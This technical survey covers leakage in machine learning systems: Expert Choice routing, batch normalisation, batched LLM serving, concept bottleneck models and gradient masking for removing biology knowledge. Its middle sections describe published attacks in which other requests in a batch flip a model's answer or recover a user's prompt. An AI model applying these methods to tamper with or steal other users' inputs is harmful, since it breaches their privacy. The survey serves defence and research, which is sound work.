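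Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a pool of four. The first three tokens score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. If the fourth scores 0.1, the expert takes the first and third. If the fourth scores 0.9, it takes the third and fourth instead, so a later token has changed the vector at the first position. A language model trains to predict the next token at every position, and it can use this leak to get information about the tokens it is supposed to predict.

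Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could pass this way. Say that a pool has T tokens and N experts, and that each token goes to K experts on average. Each expert then selects a fraction R = K/N of the tokens. The number of ways to do this is more than ((1 − R)/R) to the power RT. Taking the logarithm, multiplying by the N experts and dividing by the T tokens gives a capacity of more than

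K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token.

With 2 of 16 experts per token, R is 1/8 and the formula gives 2 × log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. About 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. The formula is conservative, since the exact count for a large pool is 8.7 bits per layer. But the formula counts every possible selection, and a model would use this full capacity to leak information only if its selections encoded nothing except future tokens.

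Wang and colleagues tested whether models use information leaked from future tokens by training 2-billion-parameter models with Expert Choice routing and varying the size of the token pool. When they reduced the pool from 8,192 tokens to 512, a quarter of one training text, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10 percent. The drop disappeared when they shuffled tokens across the batch before forming the pools, so that a token no longer shared a pool with its own continuation. This is good evidence that the leak exists and that the models use it. The lower loss does not help when the model generates text, because the future tokens do not exist yet.

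The formula does not depend on the pool's size, so it cannot explain why only the small pool caused trouble. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by noting that an expert in effect selects every token that scores above a cutoff. Once the cutoff is known, a token's score alone determines whether it is selected. Later tokens can therefore affect earlier selections only through the cutoff, and a cutoff stored with b bits can convey at most b bits per expert, however many tokens are in the pool.

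For 16 experts and 16-bit cutoffs, the limit is 256 bits per layer for the whole pool. Over nine layers, that is 4.5 bits per token for a pool of 512 tokens, which could help considerably in predicting the next token, and 0.28 bits per token for a pool of 8,192. Sun and colleagues also prove that a cutoff with unlimited precision could convey enough bits to identify any one of the possible selections, which is the logarithm of the number of selections. The earlier calculation is therefore correct for ideal numbers, but the limit on real hardware is much lower.

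Larger pools weaken the leak, but two other designs remove it. Wang and colleagues let each token choose its experts, but they add a bias to each expert's score. After every training batch, they lower the bias of overloaded experts and raise that of underloaded ones. The biases depend only on past batches, and they affect which experts a token goes to but not the weight of each expert's output. The usual method instead adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. Compared with that method, perplexity was slightly lower, at 9.50 instead of 9.56 in a 1-billion-parameter model and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in a 3-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the busiest expert's excess load was 4 percent instead of 72 percent.

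Sun and colleagues keep the cutoffs of Expert Choice but set them from a running average over past batches. A token goes to an expert if its score exceeds that expert's threshold, whatever the other tokens score. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 0.067 lower than when tokens chose their experts, which matches the effect of training on 1.6 times as many tokens. However, loads vary from batch to batch. To avoid running out of memory in training, the software still drops tokens when an expert receives more than 1.5 times its target, which makes tokens compete again. This happened rarely, and the cap does not apply when the model is in use.

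Sun and colleagues also trained a smaller model with ordinary Expert Choice and tested it with fixed thresholds. With pools of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in testing. With pools of 512,000 tokens, the two losses were nearly equal. They attribute the gap to noisy cutoffs in small pools. Losing access to future tokens would also raise the test loss, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

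### Samples in a training batch

This problem appeared earlier in image networks, where batch normalisation has long been a standard component. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both over all the images in a batch, so each image's result depends on which other images are present.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to match two random crops of the same photograph and distinguish them from crops of other photographs. With batch normalisation, the network quickly reached a low loss but did not learn good representations. The researchers suspected that the samples were exchanging information through the batch statistics. Two crops processed in the same group share a mean and a standard deviation, which the network could use to match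 them regardless of what they show. When the researchers shuffled one of the two sets of crops between processors, the statistics for each pair came from different groups and the problem went away.

In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) trained an image classifier on batches of 32 that always contained 16 classes with two images each, so every image had a partner with the same label. The classifier did well on test batches with the same pattern but made far more errors on random batches, because it had learned to rely on the partner. Normalising over groups of 16 images from different classes prevented this.

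The same leak can occur without any artificial pattern. Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in images, proposes many regions in an image and then classifies each one. With one image per processor, all the regions that a processor normalises together come from the same scene. The network's average precision, a standard detection score, was 30.7 in this setup. It rose to 41.7 when Wu and Johnson either shuffled the regions between processors or computed the normalisation statistics over all processors at once. Both fixes require extra communication between processors. Removing normalisation from this part of the network gave 41.1, so normalising with the leak was worse than not normalising at all.

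After training, a network with batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages from the training data, so test images cannot affect one another. This protects users, but it also reveals when a network has learned to depend on the other images in a batch, because that information is no longer available.

### Places in an expert

Operators put requests from different customers into one batch, and some values shared across the batch still affect results when the model is in use. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, may limit how many tokens each expert can process. If each of 96 tokens goes to two of eight experts, the average load is 24 tokens per expert, and an operator might set the limit at 1.6 times that, or 38. The software usually assigns places in batch order. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another one, so a token's result can depend on what other customers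 have sent.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that other requests in a batch could change a model's answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. They set up conditions that favoured the attack by controlling all seven other requests, placing the target last, and adding a limit of 38 places to Mixtral-8x7B, which normally has none. The answer stayed correct when the limit was 48 or higher. Here one user affects another's output without necessarily learning anything about it.

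Being first in the batch gives only partial protection. When each token goes to more than one expert, the software assigns all first choices before any second choices, so a later token's first choice can take the place that an earlier token's second choice would have had. The same rule applies within a single text, where it would let future tokens affect earlier ones.

Removing the limit closes this channel completely, but it takes extra memory and computation to handle uneven loads across experts. Hayes and colleagues also found that a higher limit or a random batch order defeated their particular method, though neither guarantees protection.

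Expert Choice makes the competition stronger, because each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch against one another. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that this can disclose another user's text. They recovered 4,833 of 4,838 characters in a test that used only the first two blocks of Mixtral, which they had converted to Expert Choice. They had the model's weights, could arrange the batch and repeat queries at will, and knew that the secrets were common English words spelled with 27 possible characters. The result shows that the channel can carry content, but it is poor evidence about the risk in a commercial service. Fixed thresholds like those of Sun and colleagues would remove the channel, because the tokens would no longer compete.

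### A shared rounding scale

Operators often quantise a network's internal values, storing each in 8 bits to save memory and time. One common method finds the smallest and largest values, divides the range between them into 255 equal steps, and rounds every value to the nearest step. In dynamic quantisation, the software recomputes the range each time the network runs. If it computes a single range for the whole batch, one user's largest value determines how coarsely it rounds everyone else's.

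If one user's values run from −1 to 1, each step is 0.0078 and a value of 0.5 is rounded to 0.502. If another request in the batch contains a 9, the range grows from 2 to 10, each step becomes 0.039, and the same 0.5 is rounded to 0.510. The first user's output now depends slightly on the second user's text, and the effect recurs at every layer that uses a shared range.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* that these small shifts can be enough to reconstruct another user's text. They recovered at least 99.6 percent of tokens in the runs that finished within four hours, but for some kinds of text only about a tenth of the runs finished. They used language models with at most 135 million parameters, batches of two requests, and exact log probabilities from the model. In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, they could nearly always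 identify an image from a known collection. When the image was not in the collection, they named the digit correctly 10 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

It is unclear how well this would work on a real service. Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial provider 20 times with randomness switched off, and the log probabilities still varied. This variation would obscure the signal, but they did not measure by how much.

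As of April 2026, one range for the whole batch was the default in one of the 8-bit modes of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in the dynamic quantisation tools of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. SGLang, another serving program, offered it as an option. Computing a separate range for each token prevents this leakage between users, although entries in the same vector still affect one another. Foerster and colleagues note that separate ranges are usually more accurate and can also be faster, because the parts of the processor do not have to wait for a maximum over the entire batch.

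### The order of addition

Even without limits or shared ranges, the size of a batch can change a user's output. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel, and their software sets the split according to the shape of the input, which includes the batch size. The numbers for a request may therefore be added in one order when it runs alone and in another when it runs with 31 others.

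Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that these differences come from how the processor adds up a token's own numbers. Neighbouring requests affect the result only through the shape of the batch, whereas in the other two channels between users their content affects it. A user could learn at most roughly how busy the service is. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, got exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64 in one test, which suggests that the software used one order of addition for all three.

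Batching has a small effect on each token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the most likely next token when Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In 16-bit arithmetic, the choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, so batching was responsible. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a further test using bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, there were 320 changes.

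When batching changes one token, the model continues from the changed text, so the difference can affect the rest of the answer. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, first alone and then in batches of varying size. The answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing in common. Anyone who assumes that a model's output at zero temperature is reproducible, for instance in a safety evaluation or a test of new software, may mistake a difference between batches for a difference between models.

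Engineers can prevent this with batch-invariant routines, which always add a token's numbers in the same order. Gond and colleagues found that one published set made matrix multiplication 63 percent slower and the normalisation step up to 50 percent slower. In a batch of 11 requests, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when just one request needed reproducible output, because all 11 had to use the slower routines. Those routines lack several optimisations for recent hardware, so better engineering could reduce the slowdown. On Apple's processors, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found identical results for the same operation at the same sizes, which suggests that rounding doesn't inevitably cause batch dependence.

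LLM-42 does not use the slow routines for everyone. It generates tokens in the usual way, then recomputes a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, so that the order of addition is always the same. It releases the tokens to the user if they match, and otherwise goes back to the last match and continues from there. For more than half of requests, it never needs to go back.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained small models to leave a wider gap between the top two scores, so that rounding differences would reverse their order less often. This reduced the number of affected answers but did not make any answer safe.

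| Fix | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch-invariant routines | Identical output in any batch | Throughput more than halved in one test |
| Recompute and go back | Identical released tokens | Grows with the share of requests that need it |
| 32-bit arithmetic | No changes in 32,640 positions | About twice the memory and computation |
| Training for wider gaps | Differing answers fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy on maths problems |

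### Testing for batch invariance

The definition of batch invariance in *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) covers every channel between users. Any sample's output must be identical to the last bit in any two batches that contain it. This is the noninterference test from computer security, with the rest of the batch as the secret input. A shared rounding range or a limit on experts would fail it, just as a change in the order of addition would.

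The test is becoming more important because AI agents now write many of the low-level routines, which developers usually judge only on speed and approximate correctness. Bao and colleagues found that 19 of 83 published routines of this kind that process batches were not batch-invariant. In one, the number of pieces in a sum depended directly on the batch size.

They then added two checks to the agents' workflow. One scans the code and rejects it if the batch size affects a setting that should stay fixed, such as how a sum is split. The other runs the same sample in several batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. With both checks, the share of new routines that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 percent, and the routines kept 91.8 percent of their speed advantage.

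Running a few batches would not be enough by itself to show that a system is batch-invariant. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size they tried, so testing only those texts would have suggested that the system was batch-invariant. But at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none.

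## Named concepts that carry extra information

Superposition makes it hard to tell what a unit represents after training, so some designers name the units beforehand and train each one to represent the concept it is named for. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the network first predicts a list of human-named concepts and then predicts the answer from those alone.

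A common test case is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as black wings or a pointed beak. An encoder estimates the probability that the bird in each photograph has each attribute. A second part, the head, predicts the species from these 112 probabilities and is often a single linear layer. If the model mistakes black wings for brown ones, a person can overwrite the wrong probabilities and the head will recompute its prediction. This correction is called an intervention.

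There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts and the head learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the head learns from the outputs of the finished encoder. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

task loss + λ · concept loss,

where λ controls how strongly training pushes the units to match their names. In all three cases, the designer intends the head to receive the named concepts and nothing else.

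### How a correct concept gives away the answer

Suppose the unit for black wings outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. Both birds have black wings and both values round to 1, so the concept cannot distinguish the two species, but the raw value can. If the two species are equally common, the raw value carries one bit of information about the species and the rounded value carries none.

A person inspecting the model sees a black-winged bird in both cases. Intervening can even make the prediction wrong. If the person sees a blackbird and changes the 0.7 to the concept's true value of 1, the head will probably predict "crow".

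Such a leak can arise even if the encoder never sees the labels. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with points in a plane that form four clusters at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The concept is whether a point lies above zero. Each side has one cluster of each label, so the concept is useless for predicting the label. But a unit that passes the height through a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a score into a probability, outputs about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88 for the four clusters. In the experiment, a classifier predicted the label with 86 percent accuracy from the raw outputs and 50 percent from outputs rounded to 0 or 1. The raw output reflects how far an input is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also carries information about anything else that varies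 with this distance.

### Odd and even digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always 0, and a head that used only those values would be right half the time. A sequentially trained model was right 69 percent of the time. Both units' outputs correlated with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

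Lockhart and colleagues ran a version with units for the digits 3 and 4. When the data contained no 3s or 4s, accuracy was 67.3 percent from the raw outputs and 50.5 percent from the rounded ones. They also tested the model on all ten digits. Perfect detectors of 3 and 4 would then allow about 60 percent accuracy, because these digits make up roughly a fifth of the images and the head can guess half of the rest correctly. The rounded outputs gave 59.6 percent and the raw ones 64.2. The leak therefore added about 17 points of accuracy in the artificial case but less than 5 in the ordinary one, at least with the simple nearest-neighbour classifier they used as the head.

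Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image falls on. With 100 of these, accuracy at telling odd digits from even was 92.4 percent from raw outputs and 78.3 percent from binary values. They take the second figure as a sign that binary concepts can leak too. However, the true values of these concepts carry information about the digit, so this is not leakage if the baseline is what the true values reveal. The result still shows that a long list of binary concepts can describe much of the input, whatever the concepts are called.

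### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

The digit units leak information about the task. A unit can also leak information about another concept, which happens when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

meaning that the unit for concept i carries more information about concept j than the true concept i does. The right-hand side is again a baseline, since birds with black wings often have black tails.

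Mahinpei and colleagues built a case in which the concepts are unrelated. Each input depends on three independent numbers x, y and z, and the answer is whether at least two of them are positive. The model has a unit for "x is positive" and another for "y is positive", but none for z. The answer depends on z only when these two concepts disagree, so a head given only the concepts can be right at most 75 percent of the time. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent. Its units for x and y each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding an unlabeled unit did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably learn the missing concept.

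For leakage about the task, the comparison of I(Ĉ; Y) with I(C; Y) can miss some cases. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead use

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

which is how many bits the unit adds for someone who already knows the true concept. Say that the answer Y consists of two independent coin flips. The concept is one of the flips, but the unit outputs the other. The unit and the true concept each carry one bit about Y, so the comparison finds no leakage, while the conditional measure finds one bit. The conditional measure is never smaller than the difference between the other two quantities, so it is the safer choice when a unit predicts its own concept badly.

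Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the unit outputs, then subtracting the second's average loss from the first's. On artificial data, the estimate fell in nearly every setting as they reduced the leakage. But a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information, and estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The method therefore seems better suited to ranking similar models than to measuring leakage in bits.

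### What makes leakage worse

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured leakage under many training settings. Their task score for each unit is

max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)/H(Y)),

averaged over the units. It would miss the coin-flip case, but it does predict a practical consequence. They replaced all of a model's predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall was between 0.49 and 0.84.

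Ordinary accuracy measures can completely fail to detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models for classifying images of simple 3D shapes that differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Both predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model's accuracy did not fall short of the reference, but the second's was 67 points below it. The second model evidently relied on the exact values of its units, as in the crow example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no strong link between concept accuracy and concept quality in models that get their concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from people.

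Parisini and colleagues identified four causes of leakage. The first is a low λ. The second is a unit that can carry more information than its concept needs. Units that output an unbounded score leaked more than units that output a probability, and raising λ did less to reduce their leakage. The third is an incomplete list of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The fourth is a head that is too simple for the task, which increased leakage in seven of nine. For example, a linear head cannot compute whether exactly one of two binary concepts is present, so joint training favors encoding the result in the units themselves.

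Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum that depended on the type of model. When λ was above about 10, the models often learned the task badly or leaked more again.

### A score that largely measures something else

The Oracle Impurity Score is a standard measure of leakage between concepts. To compute it, researchers train small probes to predict each concept from each unit, which gives a grid of AUC values. They make a second grid by predicting each concept from the true values of each concept. The score is the overall difference between the two grids, calculated from the squared differences between their entries.

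The diagonal of the first grid shows how well each unit predicts its own concept, not leakage. Parveen and Zia (2026) found in *Certified, Not Explained* that the diagonal accounted for 54 to 60 percent of the squared score in five versions of a model that assesses lung nodules in CT scans. The probes predicted each concept from its own features with an average AUC of only about 0.7, so the models scored as impure largely because they recognised the concepts poorly. Squaring is also a problem because a unit that carries less information than expected about another concept raises the score as much as one that carries more.

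The Oracle Impurity Score can therefore miss real changes. When Parveen and Zia gave each concept its own separate set of features, the average AUC for predicting other concepts fell by 0.024, but the score only moved from 0.347 to 0.349. Parisini and colleagues had found that the score was well above zero for independently trained models with binary concepts, which should not leak. The exact percentages come from one small dataset with weakly predicted concepts, and the diagonal would matter less in a model that recognises its concepts well.

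### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, but this also discards legitimate information about the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep that information with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder many times with random neurons switched off. They rounded the output of each run and gave the head the average. The table shows the head's prediction accuracy in percent.

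| Data | Rounded | Average of rounded votes | Raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to the answer | 49.5 | 49.7 | 85.6 |
| Clusters where uncertainty reveals the answer | 51.9 | 95.2 | 99.7 |
| Digits without 3 or 4 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| All ten digits | 59.6 | 59.8 | 64.2 |

In the second row, the answer is 0 exactly when the concept cannot be determined from the input, and the votes are split in those cases. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a proper use of uncertainty. Under the conditional measure it would be leakage, because the votes carry a lot of information about the answer that the true concept does not. Designers who adopt this fix have to decide whether the head may use the encoder's uncertainty.

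Independent training is another partial fix. The raw values may still contain extra information, but the head is trained only on 0s and 1s, so it does not learn to use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Sequential training lacks this advantage, as the digit experiment shows. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a method that removes correlations between the concept representations, but they could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

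Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make leakage visible instead of removing it all. They train a decision tree on the true binary concepts. Each branch ends in a group of examples that the tree cannot usefully divide further. They then let the tree split a group again using the raw value of a concept already on its branch, with the same minimum group size as before. Any new split must therefore rely on information that the binary concept lacks.

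Suppose the group with black wings contains 50 crows and 50 blackbirds, so the uncertainty about the species is one bit. A split at 0.8 on the raw wing value separates the two species completely, so it leaks one bit, and a user can see which birds the leakage affects. The method confines leakage to the groups for which the concepts are insufficient, but it requires the head to be a decision tree.

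### The case for keeping some leakage

Preventing leakage can substantially reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is short. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of birds correctly in tests by Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues that such losses make leak-free models impractical. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept that a task will need. If the answer depends on something outside the list, a representation containing only the listed concepts cannot supply that information. The designer must then either let the head receive more than the concepts or accept lower accuracy, and most users will not tolerate a large drop. On this view, the useful question is which kinds of leakage still allow people to correct the model.

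Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation divides into a concept part, which an intervention changes, and a residual R, which it leaves alone. Two conditions must hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residual supplies everything that the input X reveals about the answer beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** the information about a concept that matters for the answer is in the part that an intervention changes.

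To encourage this, the training adds a second task loss, computed with every concept set to its true value. With the best possible head, this loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), which gives sufficiency. Nothing enforces localisation directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge because using a concept that the intervention supplies is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

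The main test used a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones. It identified 73.3 percent of the birds, nearly 26 points more than the independent model, and its named units were about as accurate (an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939). It was also more accurate over the course of interventions. The same design trained without the extra loss barely responded to interventions. These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, and show that a leaky model needs suitable training to remain correctable.

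A model can respond well to interventions even if its concepts don't work as their names suggest. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which compute two vectors for each concept from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the correct vector. If training includes interventions, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector is correct for that input. Correcting the wing colour would then help partly because the selected vector contains other clues to the species. They found this in two of five datasets, including the birds. The hybrid model avoids the problem because an intervention sets the concept to 0 or 1, which contains no other information about the photograph.

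But the hybrid model is also a favourable case for the defence because its extra information travels through units that the designer added for that purpose, which is closer to a planned bypass than to a leak. Leakage is harder to defend when a named unit's own value carries the extra information, because intervening on the unit erases that information. Espinosa Zarlenga tested such models on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts. The models trained with the extra loss started out more accurate than the independent model, but lost accuracy as they received more true concepts. The argument therefore supports giving the missing information a separate channel much more than it supports tolerating leaky concept units.

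Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid model is as interpretable as the independent one by the usual measures. On average, the two models' heads shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting values. This is weak evidence about how much the head relies on the concepts, because hundreds of smaller weights can together affect the output more than the top five. The 26-point gain shows that many correct answers depend on the unnamed units.

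He replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. Such a list can't fully explain why a bird is a crow, but it can fully explain why a model answered "crow". Unlike the hybrid model's answer, the independent model's answer follows entirely from 22 numbers that a person can read, even when it is wrong.

How much this matters depends on what people use the concepts for. A birdwatcher may reasonably prefer the more accurate model, as long as its predictions still respond to corrections. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. If the model also encodes signs that the cancer has spread, a clinician can correct the grade without realising that the recommendation depends on something else. When the concepts are insufficient for a task and no more labels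 are available, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga leaves part of this concern open, accepting that leakage may make interventions much less reliable on unfamiliar data and that a model may rely on misleading correlations.

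## Parameters reserved for one kind of knowledge

A designer can reserve a block of a network's parameters for one kind of knowledge during training. Deleting the block afterwards should delete the knowledge. The main motive is safety. Knowledge about viruses helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone build a weapon, so a developer may want to give trusted researchers the full model and everyone else a version without the block. Leakage here means that some of the knowledge ends up in the rest of the network, where deleting the block can't remove it.

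The simplest alternative is to filter the dangerous text out of the training data. But each version of the model then needs its own training run, and filters are inaccurate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of hazardous biology text, but more than half of the text it flagged was harmless.

### Gradient routing and absorption

During training, the software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters to lower the loss, so a single text about viruses can change almost the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to restrict these changes by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask value of 1 lets a gradient through, and 0 blocks it.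 The forward pass, in which the network computes its output, stays the same.

They first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards zero. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation does not happen by default, because an ordinary network trained on only one group of digits still encodes the other group well.

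In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed one token, "California", to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. They call this absorption, meaning that unlabelled examples also tend to update the reserved part if they resemble the labelled ones. Absorption could make up for missing labels, but it could also cause unintended damage, since deleting the entry for California would probably affect what the model knows about Oregon.

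*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model has two small sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When the software detects an unwanted behaviour, it blocks the update to the first set and doubles the update to the second.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version of gradient routing. They reserve some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the target knowledge and divide the training text into three classes.

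| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as target | Normal | Zero the gradients of all other parameters | Reserved |
| Labelled as safe to keep | Zero the reserved parameters | Normal | All others |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved block, so it does not have to compensate for the block's deletion. The third rule lets unlabelled target text change any parameter, which is how most leakage can occur.

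The version that Cloud and colleagues tested masks the gradients of activations, the values that units produce. This lets more through than masking the gradients of the parameters themselves. Suppose that an MLP has one reserved unit with the value h₁ and one ordinary unit with the value h₂, and that its output is

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

If the gradient of the loss at y is g, the gradient for w₂ is g · h₂. With g = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, it is 1. Masking the gradient at h₂ stops it from flowing back through the ordinary unit, so the weights that feed this unit do not change. But the gradient for w₂ is still 1, so target text changes an ordinary parameter. Setting the gradient for w₂ to zero prevents this.

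The activation mask also blocks the signal that earlier layers would receive through h₂, which distorts their training. Parameter masking instead calculates every gradient normally, then discards the unwanted ones. Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers and left the others shared.

### Measuring leakage with two languages

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they moved part of the Spanish text into the unlabelled class. Whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model finished training with the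 same English loss that the filtered model had reached about 80 percent of the way through its training.

They measure leakage by comparison with ordinary training. They train a series of standard models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and find the amount that gives the same Spanish loss as the masked model after deletion. The leakage rate is

(Spanish tokens that a standard model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens that the masked model saw).

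In one run, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as a standard model trained on 965,000, so the leakage rate was about 0.007. For filtering, the rate is always 1, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell consistently as models grew across four sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the amount of training text also grew about eightfold. Unless leakage fell by a larger factor, the largest model still absorbed at least as much Spanish in total as the smallest.

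The rates may also be too low. Deleting the block can inflate the loss by making Spanish words extremely improbable without removing the model's knowledge of them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the score of each token after deletion, but they did not apply the correction when they measured leakage.

To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues calculated gradients for Spanish and English texts with all masks switched off. Relative to parameter size, Spanish text produced larger updates in the reserved parameters than in the ordinary ones. But the ordinary parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, with those from English only slightly larger. The size of the updates therefore can't explain why so little Spanish leaks. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

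### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and targeted biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, so the errors were natural. They compared masking against a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows, in percent, how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for other subjects.

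| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The compute penalty for general knowledge is thus 5 percent, though the paper's headline figure is 6 percent. The filters have negative penalties because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more general text. Masking preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter.

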